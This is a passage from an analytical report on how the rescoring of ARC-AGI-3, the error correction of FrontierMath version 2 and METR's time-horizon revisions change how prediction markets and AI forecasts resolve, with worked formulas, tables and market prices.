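which gives a q of about 40%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why nobody should read the market price as a forecast of AI progress. A trader could expect no team to come close to 85% and still buy Yes at 45%.

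### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

In ARC-AGI-3 it is not enough to finish a game. The score also depends on how many actions the system needed compared with people who were playing for the first time. For each level that a system completes,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number taken by a chosen human player, the baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking and internal use of tools don't count as actions. An unfinished level scores zero.

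The score for a game is a weighted average that counts later levels more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. A further cap keeps its score at or below 40% even if it played those three levels more efficiently. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games.

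The paper's formula and its explanation give different maximum scores for a level. As printed, the formula limits h / a to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could score up to 132%. The explanation and ARC Prize's public announcement both give 115%. Under the original scoring, limiting the ratio before or after squaring gave the same result, because the limit was 100% and the square of 1 is 1.

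### The change of April 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player, and the maximum was 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 14 April 2026, rescored the same games with the median player as the baseline and a maximum of 115%.

ARC Prize gave a reason for each change. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing, so a lucky player set a standard that equally skilled players could not reach. Under the old maximum, someone could easily beat the baseline on nearly every level and still lose points for a single weak one. Suppose a system reaches the maximum score on every level of a five-level game except level 4, where it scores 70%. Its old game score is (11 × 100% + 4 × 70%) / 15, or 92%. With a maximum of 115% per level, the average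 is 103%, which the cap for the whole game reduces to 100%.

The new baseline matters more for a system that is less efficient than people. If the second-best player needed 20 actions, the median player 30 and the system 60, the level score rises from 11% to 25%. In general, let m be the median player's number of actions divided by the second-best player's. As long as no score reaches the maximum,

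new level score = m² × old level score

The size of m depends partly on how many people finished the level. ARC Prize ranks only the people who finished, and when their number is even it uses the slower of the two middle players. With ten finishers the baseline moves from second place to sixth, but with two or three it stays at second place. In the public game sp80, only two of 12 people finished every level, so the baseline for its last level did not change. Late levels have the largest weights and usually the fewest finishers, which limits the effect of the rescoring.

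ARC Prize estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI. This estimate is of little use for predicting the effect near a 50% threshold, because the changes multiply scores and the best models scored under 1% at the time. If m is 1.2, a score of 0.4% rises by less than 0.2 points and a score of 40% by almost 18. The small gain for people is harder to explain unless the median and second-best players used nearly the same number of actions.

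The scores at release don't clearly measure the effect either. The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 at 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% under the original rules. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.50% for the same models. Claude moved from last of the three to first, which would have changed the answer to a question about which model led at release. But neither scoring change can lower a score, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, such as a new run. The same cause may have contributed to Claude's gain.

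### The market on 50%

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* opened before the rescoring. Its terms made ARC Prize's verified leaderboard the deciding source, so companies' own claims did not count, but the leaderboard's scoring rules could still change. When they did, the market's creator complained that people had traded on the leaderboard's original meaning.

The creator would have preferred to keep the old scoring and add a note to the market, but ARC Prize does not publish detailed results for its private games, and nobody else can calculate an old-style score without the action counts. The creator therefore adopted the new rules, and Manifold added an AI-written summary of the decision to the market's description. The market's probabilities were then 15% that a model would reach 50% before July 2026 and 52% that one would do so before January 2027.

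Applying the old scoring would have required no further tests, unlike using version 1's private set, because ARC Prize had the human and AI action counts. It could have published two scores for each model. Anyone can roughly estimate the difference by comparing the second-best and median players on each level in the 342 human playthroughs that ARC Prize released for the 25 public games. The estimate may not apply to the leaderboard, because ARC Prize made the hidden games harder and different in kind.

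### Whether the scoring still mattered in September

No model came close to 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before July. Later in July, Claude Opus 5 set a verified record of 30.2%. OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol using its own settings, but the model scored only 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning. The leaderboard shows both scores, and either one meets the threshold under the new scoring. The question resolves No for "before July 2026" and Yes for "before January 2027".

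Under the old scoring, the harness might have mattered. The table divides Astra's scores by m², assuming that m was the same on every level:

| Extra actions the median player needed, compared with the second-best | Standard harness, old scoring | Other harness, old scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.8% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 43.5% | 69.4% |
| 30% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| 40% | 32.0% | 51.0% |

With the standard harness, Astra falls below 50% if the median player needed 12% more actions than the second-best, which is quite plausible among ten people. With the other harness, it stays above 50% until the difference exceeds 41%. Both columns are probably too low, because Astra's score doesn't rise when it plays more efficiently than the maximum score requires. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

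The creator's choice therefore probably made no difference to this market. Astra's higher score would very likely have passed 50% under either set of rules, and its date falls in the same half-year. A question requiring 60% with the standard harness would have been much more sensitive to that choice. Astra cleared that threshold by only 2.7 points, and under the old scoring it could have fallen short if the median player had needed as little as 3% more actions than the second-best.

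## The correction of FrontierMath in June 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version 2 after finding errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. On the main part of the test, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 52.4% to about 88%. Polymarket traders were then betting on whether an OpenAI model would reach 60% or 70% by the end of the month. Both thresholds lay between the two scores, and an OpenAI model would almost certainly not have reached even 60% on version 1 by then.

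### The test and its tiers

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied. The six models tested at launch each solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

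A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that outputs its answer. The model gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Answers are usually large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model can almost never guess the correct answer, or match a wrong answer key by luck as it can on MMLU.

Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private to stop models from training on them, and its reported scores come from the private ones. OpenAI paid for the test's development and has access to some of the problems.

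| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected in June 2026 | 123 | 12 |
| Removed in June 2026 | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Private problems in version 1 | 290 | 48 |
| Private problems in version 2 | 285 | 41 |

### How the estimate of errors grew from 7% to 42%

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. It repeated the figure in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) and added that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

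On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a human review. The human review found 147 faulty problems, about 30 more than a third of the test. The paper *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) lists 135 revised problems and 12 removed ones, which adds up to the same total.

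Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced version 2, calls the errors "small but critical" without sorting them into types. The October article had listed three types: fatal ambiguities in the problem statement, faults in the answer key, and faults in the code that checks answers. Three repairs from January 2026, recorded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, show what such errors do to a score:

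- The checking code for one Tier 4 problem was faulty. Epoch AI regraded the saved answers and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 in three settings had solved it.
- Another Tier 4 problem had an error in its statement, so the saved answers were useless. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected problem.
- One of the public problems was misstated as well. Several models had given the right answer to the problem as printed, 281718171540, which was not the answer in the key.

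Each Tier 4 problem is worth 2.1 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro benefited from both Tier 4 repairs, so its score there probably rose by about 4 points. Epoch AI marked the change only with a new version number, 1.1.4. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by the blogger abvx, also lists lost minus signs and off-by-one errors among the June faults, but cites no source for them.

An AI-assisted review probably finds some errors more easily than others. Reviewers have a reason to check a problem when a model's answer differs from the key, but they can easily miss an error if the model makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Version 2 may therefore still contain a few problems that reward a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 flagged the possible errors, according to the background text of Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026), so an OpenAI model helped find errors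 that had been lowering OpenAI's scores. Other companies' models also gained, and human reviewers made the final decisions.

### Whether the settings changed as well

The published settings stayed the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) and the page for version 1 list the same prompt and the same limit of 1,000,000 tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In both versions, a model must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens, and each piece of code may run for up to 30 seconds.

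Epoch AI had made a larger change on 13 November 2025, when it raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% with the new limit. Epoch AI reran only a selection of strong, recent models, so version 1 included results obtained under both limits. But the change came before the Polymarket question opened and can't explain a jump in June.

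A different reasoning setting could explain a little of GPT-5.5 Pro's 35-point gain. Its score on version 2 comes from the "xhigh" setting, and the setting used for the 52.4% score is unconfirmed. When Epoch AI compared GPT-5's medium and high settings in 2025, the scores differed by 2 points.

### Polymarket's 60% and 70% thresholds

Polymarket opened its question on 29 January 2026. Traders could bet on each of four thresholds, 45%, 50%, 60% and 70%. A threshold would resolve Yes if "any OpenAI GPT model" reached it by 30 June. The rules named Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3 as the source and excluded studies not on the leaderboard, though they also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting". They did not name a version, since there was only one.

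GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 52.4% in April met the two lower thresholds, and traders priced both at 100%. By mid-May, only the two higher thresholds were still in doubt. The second column of prices comes from a copy of the Polymarket page saved on 17 May.

| Threshold | Price of Yes, mid-May | Price of Yes, 17 May | Total traded by 17 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 59% | $25,783 |
| 70% | 25% | 24% | $9,748 |

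These were small markets. The price for 60% fell by seven points on less than $900 of trading, so the prices may reflect the opinions of only a few people.

The notice of 11 May contained enough information for a rough estimate of the corrected score. Suppose that GPT-5.5 Pro had earned no points on the faulty problems, and that it would do as well on the repaired ones as on the rest. If e is the share of faulty problems, then

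corrected score = 52.4% / (1 − e)

| Share of the flags that were valid | Faulty problems | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 17% | 63% |
| Three quarters | 25% | 70% |
| All | 33% | 79% |

If most flags were valid, as Epoch AI believed, the corrected score would be above 60%. It would reach 70% if about three quarters were valid. A trader who made this calculation and still thought 25% was a fair price for the 70% threshold must have doubted that Epoch AI would publish the new version by 30 June or that Polymarket would accept it. Perhaps few traders made the calculation.

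Epoch AI published version 2 of FrontierMath 18 days before the deadline. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 87.7% on Tiers 1–3, so the disputed range ran from just above 52.4% to 87.7% and included both thresholds.

The 87.7% is less certain than the 52.4%. It comes from LM Council, a site that collects results from several benchmarks, and Digital Applied repeated it on 14 June. Epoch AI's newsletter of 12 June put a different model at the top, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 87%. The difference is probably due to timing. Epoch AI said in a post, copied in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that scores for the GPT Pro models would follow "shortly", so the newsletter may have gone out before GPT-5.5 Pro had one. The 87.7% also fits the new test's 285 problems, since 250 correct answers would give that score.

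The written rules favor Yes for both thresholds. They refer to a leaderboard, and after 12 June Epoch AI's current leaderboard was for version 2, with the first version labelled "old". Nothing in the rules limits the question to the January edition, although a trader who had bought No could fairly reply that people had been betting on version 1, which was the "FrontierMath Exam" in January, and that no OpenAI model had reached 60% on it. The remaining risk for Yes was that GPT-5.5 Pro's score might reach the leaderboard too late, but the ordinary GPT-5.5 had scored 72.5% on Tier 4 of version 2, so it probably exceeded 70% on the easier tiers.

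It is unconfirmed how Polymarket resolved the two thresholds or whether anyone disputed the result. The 70% market was still open, with 55 traders, on the day version 2 came out, according to Struct's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70% on the FrontierMath*, a page that tracks Polymarket data. The page lists 28 February as the closing date, but the rules it reproduces set a deadline of 30 June. The February date may be left over from an earlier draft.

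Another Polymarket question, with the same 30 June deadline, covered Google's Gemini models. In early June, Accrue's *Will Google Gemini score at least 50% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?* showed a 73% chance of reaching 40%, 46% for 45%, 25% for 50% and 29% for 60%. The last two can't both be right, because a model that scores 60% has also reached 50%. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38% on version 1, with ten problems marked wrong by Epoch AI because of connection errors. A gain two thirds the size of GPT-5.5 Pro's would have put it above all four thresholds.

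### The highest score version 1 allowed

If no system could get a point on a faulty problem, the ceiling for Tiers 1–3 was the share of sound problems:

(300 − 128) / 300 = 57.3%

The leaderboard used only the 290 private problems, and how many of the ten public ones had errors is not known. The ceiling changes little either way:

| Faulty problems among the ten public ones | Sound private problems | Highest possible score |
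|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 55.9% |
| All ten | 172 | 59.3% |

In both cases the ceiling is below 60%. A trader who bought Yes on that threshold in January was betting on a score that better mathematics alone could not reach, though nobody could have known this at the time.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that models always scored zero on faulty problems, which is nearly but perhaps not exactly true. A model could guess what an ambiguous statement meant or overlook a misprint and solve the intended problem. It could also make the same mistake as the problem's author. Since OpenAI had access to some of the problems, one of its models could in principle have learned a wrong answer from the key.

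GPT-5.5 Pro's scores can be used to estimate how often it got credit on faulty problems. It scored 52.4% on version 1, which is 152 answers marked correct out of 290. If it solved the sound problems at the same rate as it later solved version 2, 87.7%, they would account for 142 to 151 of those answers, depending on which row of the table applies. The remaining one to ten would come from the faulty problems. There were at least 118 faulty problems, so it would have received credit on at most about 8% of them. This low rate is also modest evidence that the model had not memorized the answer key.

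To score 60% on version 1, a system needed 174 correct answers. A system that matched GPT-5.5 Pro's success rate on the sound problems would also have needed 23 to 32 of the faulty ones marked correct, or about a fifth to a quarter of them. The 57% ceiling may therefore be off by a few percentage points, but a score of 60% was still very unlikely. To score 70%, even a system that solved every sound problem would have needed at least 31 faulty ones marked correct.

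Epoch AI had come close to the ceiling in October 2025 without recognizing it. It counted the private problems that at least one model had solved across 127 runs of various models, and found 165 of 290, or 57%. If all 128 faulty problems were private, only 162 private problems were sound, so at least three of the 165 must have been faulty. In that case, the assumption that models get no credit on faulty problems is slightly wrong. This is less surprising over 127 runs than in a single run, because each run is another chance for a model to give the same wrong answer as the key.

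The other 125 problems looked too hard for the models of the time. Epoch AI drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and all of them failed. It estimated that repeated runs would never get past 70%, and that about 10% of the test was faulty and 20% was too hard for then-current models. Since the private set contained 118 to 128 faulty problems, most of the unsolved ones were probably faulty rather than too hard.

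The same article cited Epoch AI's projection that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. That score was practically impossible on version 1, but a model that OpenAI had released in April reached it on version 2 with less than three weeks of that period left.

Most of GPT-5.5 Pro's gain came from repaired problems. Removing five problems could have raised its score by at most 0.9 points, from 52.4% to 53.3%. The rest of the increase came from 98 additional correct answers, and Epoch AI had repaired at most 123 private problems. Apart from random variation between runs, the model must have solved at least about four fifths of the repaired problems. These seem to have been about as hard for it as the problems that needed no repair, as one would expect if slips such as a wrong sign can occur in any problem.

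### Different leaders on Tier 4

Epoch AI describes the rankings on the two versions as similar, and Digital Applied concludes that the errors affected all models proportionally. Both are broadly right, but two leading systems, GPT-5.5 Pro and Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" (a system of several cooperating agents), changed places on Tier 4. The problem counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

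| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | 78.0% (32 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% |

A question about whether Google or OpenAI had the better Tier 4 score would have had opposite answers on versions 1 and 2. The lead on version 2 is a single problem, far less than the standard error of 6.5 points. Google's score on version 1 is also hard to compare with the others because its system ran without the limits on computing power that applied to the other systems.

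Repairs can't explain the whole change on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 13 more problems on version 2, but Epoch AI had repaired only 12. At least one of the 13 must be an unchanged problem that the model failed in April and solved in June, through chance or a different setting. Any correction that requires a new run carries this hazard, because the model also gets a second attempt at the sound problems. On a test of 41 problems, each extra success adds 2.4 points.

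Removing problems also mattered more on Tier 4 than on the lower tiers. Epoch AI dropped seven of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If GPT-5.5 Pro had solved none of those seven, removing them would alone have raised its score from 39.6% to 46.3%, enough to change the answer to a question with a threshold of 45%.

### "90% on FrontierMath before 2027"

Another Polymarket question is even less specific. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* reproduces its rules, which require a "state-of-the-art (SOTA) AI model" to score at least 90% on "the FrontierMath Exam" by 31 December 2026. The rules don't specify a tier or a version, and their main source is "information from EpochAI", which is broader than the leaderboard in the question about OpenAI.

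When version 2 appeared, 189 traders had taken part and the volume was $58,279, more than in the question with the June deadline. No model had reached 90% under any interpretation of the question. Claude Fable 5 was one problem short on Tier 4, where it had solved 36 of the 41 private problems (87.8%), and GPT-5.5 Pro was seven problems short on Tiers 1–3.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The answer now depends on the reading:

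| What "the FrontierMath Exam" means | Relevant score | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4, version 2 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, version 2 | 87.7% in June, GPT-5.5 Pro | Not in June, probably by now |
| All tiers together, version 2 | 87.1% in June, Claude Fable 5 | Not in June, probably by now |
| Tiers 1–3, version 1 | 52.4%, GPT-5.5 Pro | No, and practically impossible |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3%, GPT-6 Astra | No |

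Astra's score on Tiers 1–3 is unconfirmed. If the question covers all tiers combined, Astra needs 294 of the 326 private problems. It solved 40 of the 41 research-level problems in Tier 4, so it would need 254 of the 285 in Tiers 1–3, four more than GPT-5.5 Pro solved in June. If the question covers only Tiers 1–3, Astra needs 257, seven more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Given its Tier 4 score, it very likely solved at least 257, which would make the answer Yes on every reading of version 2.

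Epoch AI's usage partly supports the reading based on Tiers 1–3. In the October 2025 article, "FrontierMath" always means the private problems in those tiers. But on the page for version 2, the "full FrontierMath dataset" includes all four tiers.

The last row of the table is a different test with a similar name. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, which gives its score of 3%. A resolver would have little reason to choose this test, because it did not exist when the market opened and its makers present it under its own name. Someone who searched for "FrontierMath" and the name of the latest model could still find both 3% and 97.6%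 for the same system.

The market's deadline has not yet passed. It was open on 12 June, but its status since then is unconfirmed. If Polymarket has not resolved it, a trader who expects No is mostly betting that the resolver will require version 1, or a score for Tiers 1–3 that Epoch AI has not yet published.

### The AI 2025 survey and its 40% forecast

The correction also affects a forecast that had already been graded. In the AI 2025 survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments to the public, 421 people predicted the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Their median was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. In a review of the survey written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI judged the median forecasts on benchmarks to be mostly "on the money".

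The model scored 40.7% on version 1 by solving 118 of 290 problems. The private set contained only 162 to 172 sound problems, so the model had solved about 70% of those it could reasonably have been expected to solve. The review does not name the model, and its score on version 2 is unconfirmed. If its score rose in the same proportion as GPT-5.5 Pro's, it would be about 68%, and the median forecast would be 28 points too low.

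The forecast of 40% was an excellent prediction of the number Epoch AI would report, but it was much too low as a prediction of how much advanced mathematics AI would be able to do. Errors in the test hid the difference. Forecasters who checked the published error rate would have found 7%, which implies a maximum score of 93%, well above 40%. Nobody could have deliberately allowed for an error rate of 43%, so the close match was partly luck.

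The faults may matter less for the forecast of growth. The survey gave the starting score as 2%, or 24% after OpenAI announced o3. If faulty problems were equally common throughout the test, they lowered the scores at the start and end of the year by about the same proportion. Someone who expected the 24% to grow by two thirds would then have been right on either version, while someone who expected a rise of 16 points would have been right only on the original.

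The 24% is a weak starting point for that comparison because OpenAI ran the test itself, and may have used more computing power than Epoch AI or an earlier set of 180 problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's test of o3-mini gave 11%. The survey's forecasters therefore started from a score produced under one set of conditions and were graded under another, months before anyone knew that two fifths of the problems were faulty.

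## METR's time horizon and composite indices, where past scores are re-estimated

METR, a research institute, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It calculates this "time horizon" from a curve fitted to a model's results on more than 200 tasks, so changing the tasks or the fitting method can change the estimates for models it has already tested. Both changed in early 2026. In January, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, crossing a five-hour threshold. In March, Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. Composite indices, which combine several benchmarks into one number, are also hard to use for forecast thresholds. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores 61 on one edition of the Artificial Analysis index and 53 on a later one.

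### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to complete them as fast as they can and averages the times of successful attempts. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

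Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 80%:

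80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If METR raised the human completion time for every task by 20%, every model's horizon would rise by 20% without any new runs.

Results on very short tasks can affect even a horizon of many hours. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A model that stopped making careless mistakes could therefore drop below a ten-hour threshold.

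### What changed in January and March

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others, mostly because the old descriptions were confusing, the grading code had errors or a model could easily cheat. It changed the human completion time for 26 of the updated tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

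On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its program had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, tended to lower those of weak models, and generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction, which is a rescoring in this report's terms, removed the penalty's effect and lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

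| Model | Before | After | Difference | Change by METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% | January edition |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% | January edition |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% | January edition |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | January edition |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min | −17% | March correction |

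The January edition raised the estimated time horizons of recent models and lowered those of older ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time of the best horizon, measured from 2024 onward, fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the first edition, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A forecasting question about one of the remaining 19 may therefore have no estimate in the new edition to resolve it.

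Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell by two and a half hours in March because its success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer and few tasks are long enough to test it near its 50% point. The size of the drop is misleading, since the correction lowered its expected success rate on a 14.5-hour task only from 50% to 47%.

Secondary sources can mix old and new values. A copy of Wikipedia's *METR* article gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes in the text and 11 hours 59 minutes in the table. The table still has the January figures for Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3, probably because editors corrected only the leading model. A resolver who relied on the table would be comparing horizons estimated with two different fitting methods.

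### A five-hour threshold for Claude Opus 4.5

Suppose a forecasting question asked whether METR would give Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of at least five hours (300 minutes). METR's first estimate for the model, published in December 2025, was 289 minutes, and METR revised it to 320 minutes in January. The question would resolve No with a deadline of 31 December and Yes with a deadline of 31 January, unless its criteria specified which edition of the estimates to use.

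The new tasks account for the reversal. When METR reran the old tasks with the new software, Opus 4.5's time horizon fell by 19 minutes to 270. Replacing the old tasks with the new set then raised it by 50 minutes. Some of each difference is random variation between runs.

The answer changed, although the model's expected performance on five-hour tasks barely did. Using the 80% horizons in Wikipedia's table (27 minutes on the first edition and 42 on the second), the formula gives a success rate on a five-hour task of 49.5% for the first edition and 51.1% for the second. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours on the first edition, and from just under three hours to 12 hours on the second. A week before the new edition, a main author of the original time horizon paper warned in a piece for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise these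 measurements are.

The March correction may have reversed the answer again, since a drop of more than 6.25% would put Opus 4.5 back under five hours. Its corrected value is unconfirmed, but it probably dropped by less than the 17% for Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.6 is closer to the upper end of the test.

Other reasonable choices by METR would change these two models' values more than either revision did. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which it did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization, so including them is defensible. But if a future edition excluded them, Opus 4.6 would fall below an eight-hour threshold that it now passes easily.

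### Markets on METR's numbers

One Manifold market on the best time horizons of 2026 had separate answers for "over 12 hours" and "over 14 hours", each of which could resolve early. METR added Opus 4.6 to its list on 20 February. The model's published value met both thresholds for eleven days, until a revision on 3 March put it just over a minute short of the lower one. The dates on which the two answers resolved are unconfirmed, but a resolver who acted in February would have relied on a figure that METR soon withdrew. The timing did not affect the final answers, because in May METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

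The correction did not affect Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, which offered ranges instead of thresholds, because both values for Opus 4.6 lie between 8 and 16 hours. Traders put 92% on that range in a later copy of the market. Wide ranges protect a question from most revisions, although a revision can still move a value across a nearby boundary.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from the AI 2026 Forecasting Survey, run by AI Digest. Forecasters had to submit their answers by 25 January, four days before METR released the new edition. The question switches to an updated set of tasks if that set is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" at the same task length. METR has doubts about whether the difficulty is the same, so a trader has some grounds to object to the switch. The criteria leave the final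 decision to Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project.

The new edition makes progress since 2024 look faster, but it will probably make progress in 2026 look slower because, as one trader pointed out, it raised the values for late 2025, from which the 2026 growth starts. Suppose the best model a year after Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 24 hours. The doubling time would be 5.2 months using the old edition's 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, and 5.5 months using the new edition's 320. The market has separate answers for 5 to 5.5 months and 5.5 to 6, so the winning answer could depend on which edition is used. This calculation is simplified, since the actual rule fits a line through all the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months.

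A trader on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* reported a rough poll that asked about a dozen METR staff what METR's best time horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would not end up ambiguous.

### Effects on longer forecasts

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project updated their forecasts of when AI will reach various levels of ability. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cites METR's new edition as one reason for the changed dates. They now put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

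A simple projection shows how much an edition can matter to such dates. Take the horizon of Opus 4.5 and ask when a model will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, if growth continues at the rate since 2024:

| | First edition | January edition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doublings needed | 5.05 | 4.91 |
| Doubling time | 109 days | 89 days |
| Time until 160 hours | 550 days | 435 days |

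The new edition brings the date forward by almost four months. About 16 days of that come from the higher starting value and the rest from the shorter doubling time. The re-estimates of older models therefore affect a long-range forecast more than the latest model's value does, although a question with a threshold would depend only on that value.

Some revisions are too small to affect a forecaster's conclusion. In January 2026 one forecaster, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, they called their software forecasts much too conservative. The March correction gives little reason to revise that judgment, since even at the corrected 12 hours Opus 4.6 was only one doubling short of the prediction, with ten months left.

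### The panel's forecasts of the 80% horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, in which respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 among the public.

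The institute's summary calls the source "METR's task-completion time horizon benchmark" without specifying an edition. The full question may specify one, but this is unconfirmed. The 1.5-hour baseline shows which edition forecasters started from, because the highest 80% horizon on the first edition was 32 minutes. It does not show how the question would resolve if METR publishes another edition before December.

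On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median but 18 minutes below the experts'. The March correction had raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by 11%, from 63 minutes to 70, but lowered its 50% horizon. Another correction that raised 80% horizons by 11% would take Mythos Preview to about 3 hours 27 minutes, past the experts' median, without any new model.

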